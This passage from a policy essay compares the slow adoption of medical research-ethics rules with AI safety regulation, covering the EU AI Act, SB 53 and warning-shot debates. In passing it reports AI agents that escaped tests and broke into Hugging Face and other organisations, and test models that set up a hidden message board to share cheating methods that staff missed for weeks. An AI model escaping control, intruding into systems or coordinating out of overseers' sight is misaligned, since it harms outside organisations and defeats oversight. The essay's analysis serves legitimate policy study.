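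The Act's definitions support Scannell. They define putting a system into service as supplying it for first use, or for the company's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose, and breaking into Hugging Face was not an intended purpose. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, argues that the Act can apply to models that companies use only internally, but even on that reading, the testing that comes before such use arguably falls outside the Act.

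There is also a practical case for the exemption. Regulators want developers to look for dangerous abilities before releasing a model. A company that risks a large fine whenever a test goes wrong may run fewer tests or say less about the results.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a reason for somebody to regulate escapes, but it is weak support for this reading of the law, because the Act's exemption for testing depends on whether the company has released the model, not on what the model damages. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, which an accidental escape hardly resembles.

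The Commission has a better argument based on the duties that come with selling a powerful model. Pistillo points out that developers of models covered by the Act must manage serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. The quoted wording comes from the Act's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. According to Lexis+, the Commission had also recognised in a question-and-answer paper that some duties relate to development. On this view, the offence would be failing to assess the risks of internal research properly, rather than the escape itself. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report describes the possible case in the same way.

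This argument is strongest for models the companies sell, such as GPT-5.6, and much weaker for OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage but was never meant for release. If the exemption covers that model, the Act's rules are weakest when a developer is testing its most capable system with the safeguards off. The Prussian directive of 1900 had a similar flaw because it exempted immunisation. California's law avoids part of the problem by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

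The timing of the break-ins may also make it harder for the Commission to fine the companies. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine the companies under the Act. The companies already had duties under the Act, but they could argue that any penalty would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it investigated how the companies have contained their agents since that date.

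## What the cases share and whether AI safety rules will wait for a scandal

The European Union made its rules for AI models binding before the agents' break-ins became public. The Nuremberg judges wrote the Code after the worst harm was over, and nobody with authority over ordinary American researchers required them to follow it. The other cases differ just as widely in what prompted the rule, when it became binding and who could punish people for ignoring it.

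| Case | What prompted the rule | Written | Binding | Who enforced it | What changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consent rules | Press reports about hospital experiments | 1900, 1931 | 1900; disputed for 1931 | Clinic heads and employers, rarely | No clear change |
| The Code in American hospitals and prisons | Nazi camp experiments | 1947 | Never as a whole | Nobody | Later grant rules; a federal halt to prison research |
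| AEC and Pentagon rules | Fear of lawsuits; plans for weapons research | 1947, 1953 | 1947, 1953, for some research | The agencies themselves | Disclosure in 1975, which stopped the Army's chemical tests |
| Declaration of Helsinki | No single event | 1964 | Not binding | Nobody | No clear early change |
| Drug law and grant rule | Thalidomide; officials' worries and the Brooklyn injections | 1962, 1966 | 1962, 1966 | FDA; Public Health Service | The threat of losing grants |
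| Tuskegee and the 1974 law | Press disclosure in 1972 | Mostly 1966 to 1971 | 1974 | The health department | Disclosure, then a legal duty to have review boards |
| AI companies' pledges | Forecasts of danger | 2023, 2024 | 2026, in California | The state | Too early to tell |
| Companion chatbots | Children's deaths and their families' lawsuits | 2025 | November 2025 in New York, January 2026 in California | States and, in California, families | Lawsuits |
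| Escaped AI agents | Forecasts of danger; the break-ins came later | 2024 | August 2025, in the EU | European Commission, from August 2026 | Disclosure by the companies |

The last column is the least certain, because several pressures usually acted at once. Still, practice changed most clearly where someone outside the profession or company could make ignoring a rule expensive. The Public Health Service could withhold grants, and grieving families could sue Character.AI. Scandal is a less reliable common factor. The Neisser affair led to a directive that doctors soon forgot, and officials' own worries contributed at least as much as bad publicity to the grant rule of 1966.

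### How long the Code waited

The length of the Code's delay depends on what counts as adopting it. Measured from 1947, there are at least four reasonable answers:

| End point | Delay | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson memorandum, 1953 | 6 years | The Pentagon had secretly made nearly the whole Code binding on some weapons research |
| Declaration of Helsinki, 1964 | 17 years | Doctors' associations had endorsed most of its ideas |
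| Public Health Service order, 1966 | 19 years | Universities could lose grants if no committee reviewed how researchers obtained consent |
| Federal regulations and National Research Act, 1974 | 27 years | Consent and committee review had the force of law |

Waiting for the Common Rule of 1991, which covered most federal agencies, would stretch the delay to 44 years.

Only the Pentagon adopted nearly all of the Code's text. The measures of 1966 and 1974 took up the idea of consent and added prior review, which the Code lacks. The legal scholar Leonard Glantz, whom Moreno cites, argued that the Code had little influence on federal research regulations, although his survey left out the defence agencies. Consent became law 27 years after the Code, but if Glantz is right, the Code may have had little to do with it.

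Moreno thinks this is the wrong test. He argues that a code can be influential without immediate, open acceptance, and that the principle of consent "proved hard to ignore" even while doctors tried to reshape it. The history of Harvard and Helsinki gives him some support, since doctors would hardly have spent years rewriting a document they could safely ignore. But his standard is so loose that almost any later consent rule would count as evidence of the Code's influence.

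The 19-year gap between the Nuremberg Code and the 1966 order is the most useful figure for a comparison with AI, because California's SB 53 is a similar kind of rule. It lets each developer write its own safety framework, much as the order let each university choose its own principles. SB 53 became binding 29 months after the first White House pledges on AI.

### Why the rules lay dormant

American doctors said the Code was meant for Nazis, which helps explain its neglect in the 1950s and Harvard's objection. But German doctors after 1900 and the Army's researchers at Edgewood disregarded rules that plainly applied to them.

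Poor fit is a similarly limited explanation for the delay. The Code made no provision for children or unconscious patients, but the German guidelines of 1931 did, and doctors seem to have neglected those guidelines too. Better drafting would have removed an excuse for ignoring the Code, but it probably wouldn't have done much more.

The absence of penalties explains more of the cases. The directive of 1900, the Code and the Declaration of Helsinki carried no penalties, and there is little sign that any of them quickly changed what researchers did. After the order of 1966 threatened universities' grants, review committees spread quickly.

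Besides a penalty, enforcement seems to need someone who is willing to use it and does not want the results of the research too badly. The secretary of the Army could refuse experiments but had an interest in their results, and the Army gave way to Harvard although it could have withheld contracts. The Public Health Service imposed review on universities but left its own syphilis study alone.

Secrecy hid the plutonium injections and the tests at Edgewood, but it does not explain most of the other abuses, because Neisser, the Tuskegee investigators and many of the researchers whom Beecher criticised published their work. Other doctors had the information and did not object. Moreno notes that American magazines also printed occasional critical articles about "human guinea pigs" in the years after the war. Those articles caused no lasting public outcry.

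Consent rules evidently did not need a collapse of trust in medicine. A narrower loss of faith, in researchers' ability to police themselves, may have been enough. In the 1990s, more than twenty years after the Tuskegee disclosure, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments interviewed hundreds of patients across the country and, according to Moreno, found widespread trust in doctors and medical institutions among research subjects. People who agree to join a study are probably more trusting than those who refuse. Perhaps Americans trusted their doctors too much to be outraged before the late 1960s, which would fit the timing of the American reforms. But the German press was openly hostile to hospital researchers in 1899, and the resulting directive still lay dormant.

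None of the five explanations covers every medical case. The lack of an independent enforcer comes closest, and the others help explain why so few people demanded one.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientists have a more general account of why governments suddenly act on problems they have long ignored. John Kingdon set it out in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He built on the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist separately and combine unpredictably.

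Kingdon described three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. The policy stream contains proposals that experts and campaigners have already worked out, and the politics stream includes the national mood, pressure from interest groups and which party holds power. When the three come together, they open a policy window, a brief opportunity for change. His theory therefore predicts that a disaster will change little unless someone has a solution ready and politicians are receptive. It also allows for change without a disaster, because statistics or complaints about an existing programme can draw attention to a problem.

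Kingdon called a crisis or disaster that draws attention in this way a focusing event, though he also applied the term to powerful symbols and to politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition of a "potential focusing event", which must be sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of harm, affect a particular place or community, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

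Birkland's theory predicts that such an event will bring a surge of attention, most of it critical of existing policy, which gives reformers an opening. In a 2019 conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, he called his earlier view of how people learn from these events "at best incomplete". He now thinks an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but may equally change nothing. A large event also becomes a symbol that each side interprets to suit its own aims.

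DeLeo and colleagues give examples of both results. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, because the opposing sides fill the debate with rival accounts of the problem. One-off events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, and governments more often act after repeated experience. Even a new law doesn't prove that legislators have learned anything, since many laws simply send more money to existing programmes.

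Several of the medical cases fit this account. Kefauver's drug bill had stalled until the thalidomide story broke. When the Tuskegee study made the news in 1972, the health department already had a research policy that Congress could turn into law, and Senator Kennedy was looking for a cause. President Nixon signed the Act just under two years later, within the period in which Birkland looks for an event's effects. But Hubert Humphrey's proposal for an independent board was also ready, and it failed. The open window made some kind of law likely, and lobbying in Congress determined what the law contained.

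The Tuskegee study fits Birkland's definition only if the news coverage counts as the sudden event, since the harm had gone on for forty years. No comparable event preceded California's SB 53. Tech Policy Press' *The end of the beginning for AI policy* says that an AI policy window opened in 2022, before most of the truly harmful capabilities had appeared, and that this invited attempts to regulate technologies that did not yet exist. Harm had not driven earlier American policy either. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, a study of 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, finds that they gave minimal attention to events or indicators that pointed to social and ethical problems.

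Kingdon's theory fits SB 53, but it would fit almost any new law, because a historian can look back and find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood. Birkland admits that his theory works only in hindsight. Both theories are more useful for listing what reformers need than for forecasting.

### The prediction and its premises

The prediction drawn from the Code is that AI safety rules written after an early incident will lie unused until a later disclosure forces their adoption. Written out as an argument, it needs four premises:

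1. Companies and governments write safety rules early, but give nobody the power to punish those who break them.
2. Companies do not follow a costly rule unless someone outside can punish them.
3. Legislators do not create that power until harm or rule-breaking known to insiders becomes public.
4. Such a disclosure eventually comes.

Therefore, early AI safety rules will lie unused until a disclosure forces their adoption.

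Early AI rules have largely lacked penalties. No law enforced the White House and Seoul pledges, and OpenAI's safeguards for suicidal users were its own policy. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which legislators finished two years before the agents' break-ins. The Commission can now fine developers who violate it.

The premise about costly rules also has good support. Leading developers weakened their promises to pause, and a pause could have ended their lead. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors only after several families had sued. But companies partly followed the rules, so "unused" is too strong. Most of the Seoul signatories published a safety framework, ChatGPT often directed suicidal users to help, and Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins although no rule clearly required it to.

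The third premise is the weakest. California, New York and the European Union passed laws on advanced AI without waiting for a scandal. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order for national-security vetting in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's announcement. The chatbot case fits the premise much better, because New York and California acted only after a lawsuit drew attention to a child's death.

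The weaker prediction, that legislators will not pass *strict* rules before a scandal, fits the mild American laws better. The AI Act counts against it, unless the exemption for research turns out to cover the tests in which the break-ins happened.

A disclosure may also never come. The break-ins and the chatbot deaths became public within months, but in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) gives a more typical example from her work as an AI auditor. A university's chatbot, meant to answer general questions about things like the academic calendar, had been opening students' personal records. Engineers fixed the fault but kept no record of it, because no rule required one. The AI Act would not have required a report either, since it does not count a near miss that harms nobody as a serious incident. Outsiders learned of the fault only because the university had chosen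 to hire an auditor.

Even a whistleblower as persistent as Peter Buxtun can disclose only what insiders know, and they may not know about harm caused by AI. In spring 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing set up a hidden message board to share ways of cheating, and the staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

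The prediction is therefore wrong as stated, because legislators have already adopted some rules without a scandal. It is not yet clear whether they will enforce or tighten those rules before something worse happens.

### Who expects warning shots to help

Some people concerned about AI expect a frightening but survivable incident to bring the rules they want. *On using crises to shift political will for AI*, an essay from August 2026, makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that governments act strongly when people feel a problem badly enough to accept the burdens of solving it. Its examples include the London smog that led to Britain's Clean Air Act, the toxic waste at Love Canal that led to the American Superfund law, and thalidomide. The essay suggests that if the July break-ins had hit a hospital or an airport instead of another AI company, the public would have demanded much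 more than incident reports.

The thalidomide crisis led Congress to pass strict drug-testing requirements that have lasted for more than sixty years. But the same law let doctors skip consent whenever they thought this best for the patient. The crisis had alarmed people about unsafe drugs, but not about being given drugs without their knowledge. An AI incident could likewise produce strict rules about whatever went wrong that time and leave related dangers unaddressed.

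At least one head of an AI company apparently shares a grim version of the essay's hope. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told NDTV that a chief executive had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell repeated the story in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. The remark is second-hand and the executive is unnamed, so it is slight evidence about what governments will do.

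### Who expects weak, misdirected or no rules

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Ortutay and colleagues that people should treat OpenAI's July disclosure as a warning not to make models smarter. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's companion website, gives reasons to doubt that such warnings will work. According to the page, an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first, so any disaster that people survive would come from a much weaker system. People might then respond to the dangers of that system rather than those of a more capable one. The two views are consistent, because Soares can think people should heed a warning without expecting them to.

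Other campaigners object to waiting for a disaster. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, calls the hope for one a "fantasy of easy, free support" for AI safety. Policymakers cannot count on a convenient disaster, and efforts to persuade the public have to start before one happens.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay from summer 2026, lists the conditions an incident must meet to succeed as a warning. It must be likely to happen, come early enough, make a strong impression, be sudden and unexpected, and be visibly connected to AI. It must also turn people against further AI development, and campaigners need a policy ready. The essay then grades several possible disasters against these conditions. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be shocking, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and governments might respond by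 using more AI to defend against the next one. The essay also notes that Covid-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet countries have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

The essay concludes that there may be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response, by which it means halting the development of more capable AI. This is a very high standard, and someone who wanted compulsory audits and incident reports could be satisfied with much less. The essay also leaves rogue AI systems for later research, so it does not assess the kind of incident that happened in July.

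A mathematical model gives another reason for doubt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AI development as a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts both competitors, whoever causes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and either company's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that does 200 in damage to each company. The winner can expect 100 − 20 = 80, and the loser −20. If a warning shot persuades both that a disaster would do 400 in damage, the figures fall to 60 and −40. Winning is still better by 100, so neither company has a reason to slow down.

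The result can be worse if each company thinks its own system is safer, because the worse it expects a disaster to be, the more it wants to finish first. Suppose a company puts the risk of disaster at 5 percent with its own system and 10 percent with its rival's. Winning is then better than losing by 110 if a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and by 120 if the loss would be 400.

In the model, an incident could still slow the race if it led governments to change what the companies stand to gain or lose, for example by making them liable for damage. The Public Health Service changed universities' incentives in roughly this way in 1966. The model gives reason to doubt that fear alone will restrain competitors, but it does not show that governments will fail to act.

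In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) worries that lawmakers will act on the wrong problem. She argues that OpenAI described a failure of its own security as proof of how powerful its models were. On 22 July, the day after the announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick thinks the incident called for more ordinary remedies, such as independent audits of test environments and liability for harm to outsiders. She also warns that a badly chosen rule is hard to remove, as with cookie notices on websites.

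This is a fair criticism of the bill's name and emphasis, but by Klonick's own account the bill would also make companies report safety incidents, which is one of her remedies. Her complaint that most rules ignore what companies do internally has support elsewhere. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards for risky internal uses of advanced models, and the SAFE AI Act, proposed later in the year, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The first bill after an incident may be a poor guide to what legislators eventually pass.

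Some warnings get hardly any response. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several that came before the July disclosures. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several break-ins. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April Anthropic disclosed in a 244-page document that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages.

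According to the essay, the July incidents may have drawn a response partly because the companies themselves stressed their importance. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote separately to OpenAI demanding answers. The essay's explanation is plausible, since the Tuskegee study also caused an outcry only when a journalist presented it as a scandal.

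If presentation matters so much, people who want better rules can prepare before the next incident. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the response to one could easily be good or bad, so it is worth trying to influence. Kingdon's theory also supports preparing early, because a policy window closes too quickly for anyone to write a policy from scratch.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, would not wait for an incident. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s benefited from demands for more evidence before regulation. They propose that the first rules should help people find and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules. A lack of evidence is a poor reason to delay rules meant to collect it, and these rules would also help with the problem of unrecorded faults.

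The medical cases fit the prediction of weak or partial rules better than the prediction of no rules. Thalidomide and the Tuskegee disclosure both led to laws, but these were weaker than some reformers wanted. It is too soon to say which prediction the July break-ins will support. Congress had passed nothing in response by early December, but on Birkland's two-year measure, the effects of the break-ins could appear as late as July 2028.

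### What other comparisons with research ethics conclude

Several writers have looked to research ethics for lessons about AI. In *We've Been Here Before*, the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser compare AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology and medical research, and forensic science. They conclude that experts policing themselves is never enough, that people outside the field must help write the rules, and that the rules need regular review as the technology changes. They consider the review boards of 1974 imperfect and bureaucratic, but point out that the boards did not stop research.

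Aidinoff and Kaiser trace this system to abuses revealed in the 1970s, which leaves out the 1966 grant rule. Their example of genetic engineering does more to challenge the idea that rules come only after scandals. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and his colleagues called for a voluntary pause in experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to draft safety recommendations, and in June 1976 the government issued guidelines for NIH-funded researchers.

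The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the evening the guidelines came out. A local board then questioned scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for months, under the threat of a complete ban. In February 1977 the city adopted its own law, with a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Nobody had been hurt, yet binding rules came within three years of the scientists' first letter. The officials had strong leverage, because researchers needed NIH grants and could not easily move their laboratories out of town.

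A purely voluntary scheme had gone badly in physics. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists to stop publishing results on nuclear fission because he feared an atomic bomb. Some refused, and he could not make them comply. Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on the subject were disappearing, which confirmed their suspicion that fission had military uses.

Other researchers have tried to copy the review board itself. Existing boards rarely examine AI research, because under federal rules they must protect a study's participants and should not consider the long-term effects of applying its results. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a board at Stanford University that reviews AI projects for their risks to society. Researchers seeking money from a large AI programme there must explain these risks and how they will reduce them, and they receive no money until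 a panel from several disciplines has finished its review.

In its first year the board considered 41 proposals. It asked for at least one further round of discussion on every large project and on 29 percent of the small ones. In a survey, 58 percent of the researchers said that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. These results are encouraging, although researchers who hope for further grants may be reluctant to criticise a process they must go through to get them. Stanford's experience, like that of 1966, suggests that researchers accept review when funding depends on it. It is less useful as a guide to regulating frontier developers, who do not need university grants.

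Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, examine a weaker form of control. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require a statement about the wider effects of each paper submitted to it. Reviewers sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, who rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers made changes. Prunkl and colleagues see an obvious disadvantage compared with medical review boards, which review a study before it starts rather than after the work is done. They also warn that researchers may treat the statement as a box to tick, a criticism also made of review boards.

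### How AI differs from medical research

There were too many medical researchers, in too many places, for officials to supervise every study. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, so a small team of inspectors could visit them all, and nobody would have to persuade thousands of people individually. But a government that depends on a handful of companies may hesitate to punish any of them. The Army backed down even though Harvard was only one of its contractors.

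AI also changes much faster. A rule about telling patients the truth was as useful in 1966 as it had been in 1947, so the Code could be neglected for 19 years without becoming obsolete. A rule that refers to a specific amount of computing power or set of dangerous abilities could be out of date in two or three years. If an AI rule is neglected for long, people may be able to reuse only its general idea, such as outside review, and will have to rewrite the rest.

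The most serious difference is that an AI disaster might leave no society able to reform. The Tuskegee disclosure came too late for many of the men, but in time to protect later research subjects. Although it is disputed whether AI could do irreversible harm on a large scale, even a modest chance of it makes learning from disasters a poor plan. This gives governments a reason to act early but does not make them more likely to do so, since competitors in the model of the AI race can share a fear and still keep racing.

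Finally, many AI rules were written before the harm occurred. Writing rules early helps because a solution will be ready if an opportunity for reform arises. But early rules may also describe the wrong danger. The AI Act and SB 53, for example, may define reportable incidents too narrowly to cover the July break-ins.

### Cases that nobody studies

These nine cases are a poor sample of safety rules in general. Historians study the Nuremberg Code because people eventually came to admire it. They write little about rules that stayed neglected, so the known cases exaggerate how often a profession revives a neglected rule. The directive of 1900 would be even more obscure if later scholars had not looked for precursors to the Code.

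Rules that worked from the start also attract little attention. The Atomic Energy Commission's committees on radioisotopes seem to have controlled physical risks fairly well in the 1950s, and they are far less famous than the Tuskegee study. Leaving out such successes makes scandals look more necessary than they are. The record of disasters is selective too, because writers are more likely to remember thalidomide than disasters that changed nothing.

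The American cases of 1947, 1962, 1966 and 1974 also involved many of the same institutions and some of the same people, so they are not separate tests of a theory.

One rule that has not yet been adopted deserves more study than it gets. Companies that make DNA to order could check whether a customer is trying to obtain a dangerous virus, and *On using crises to shift political will for AI* describes almost unanimous support for requiring this, including from the industry. In August 2026 the American bill to require it had been in committee for more than seven months. The essay argues that Congress finds other bills more urgent because no terrorist has recently exploited the gap.
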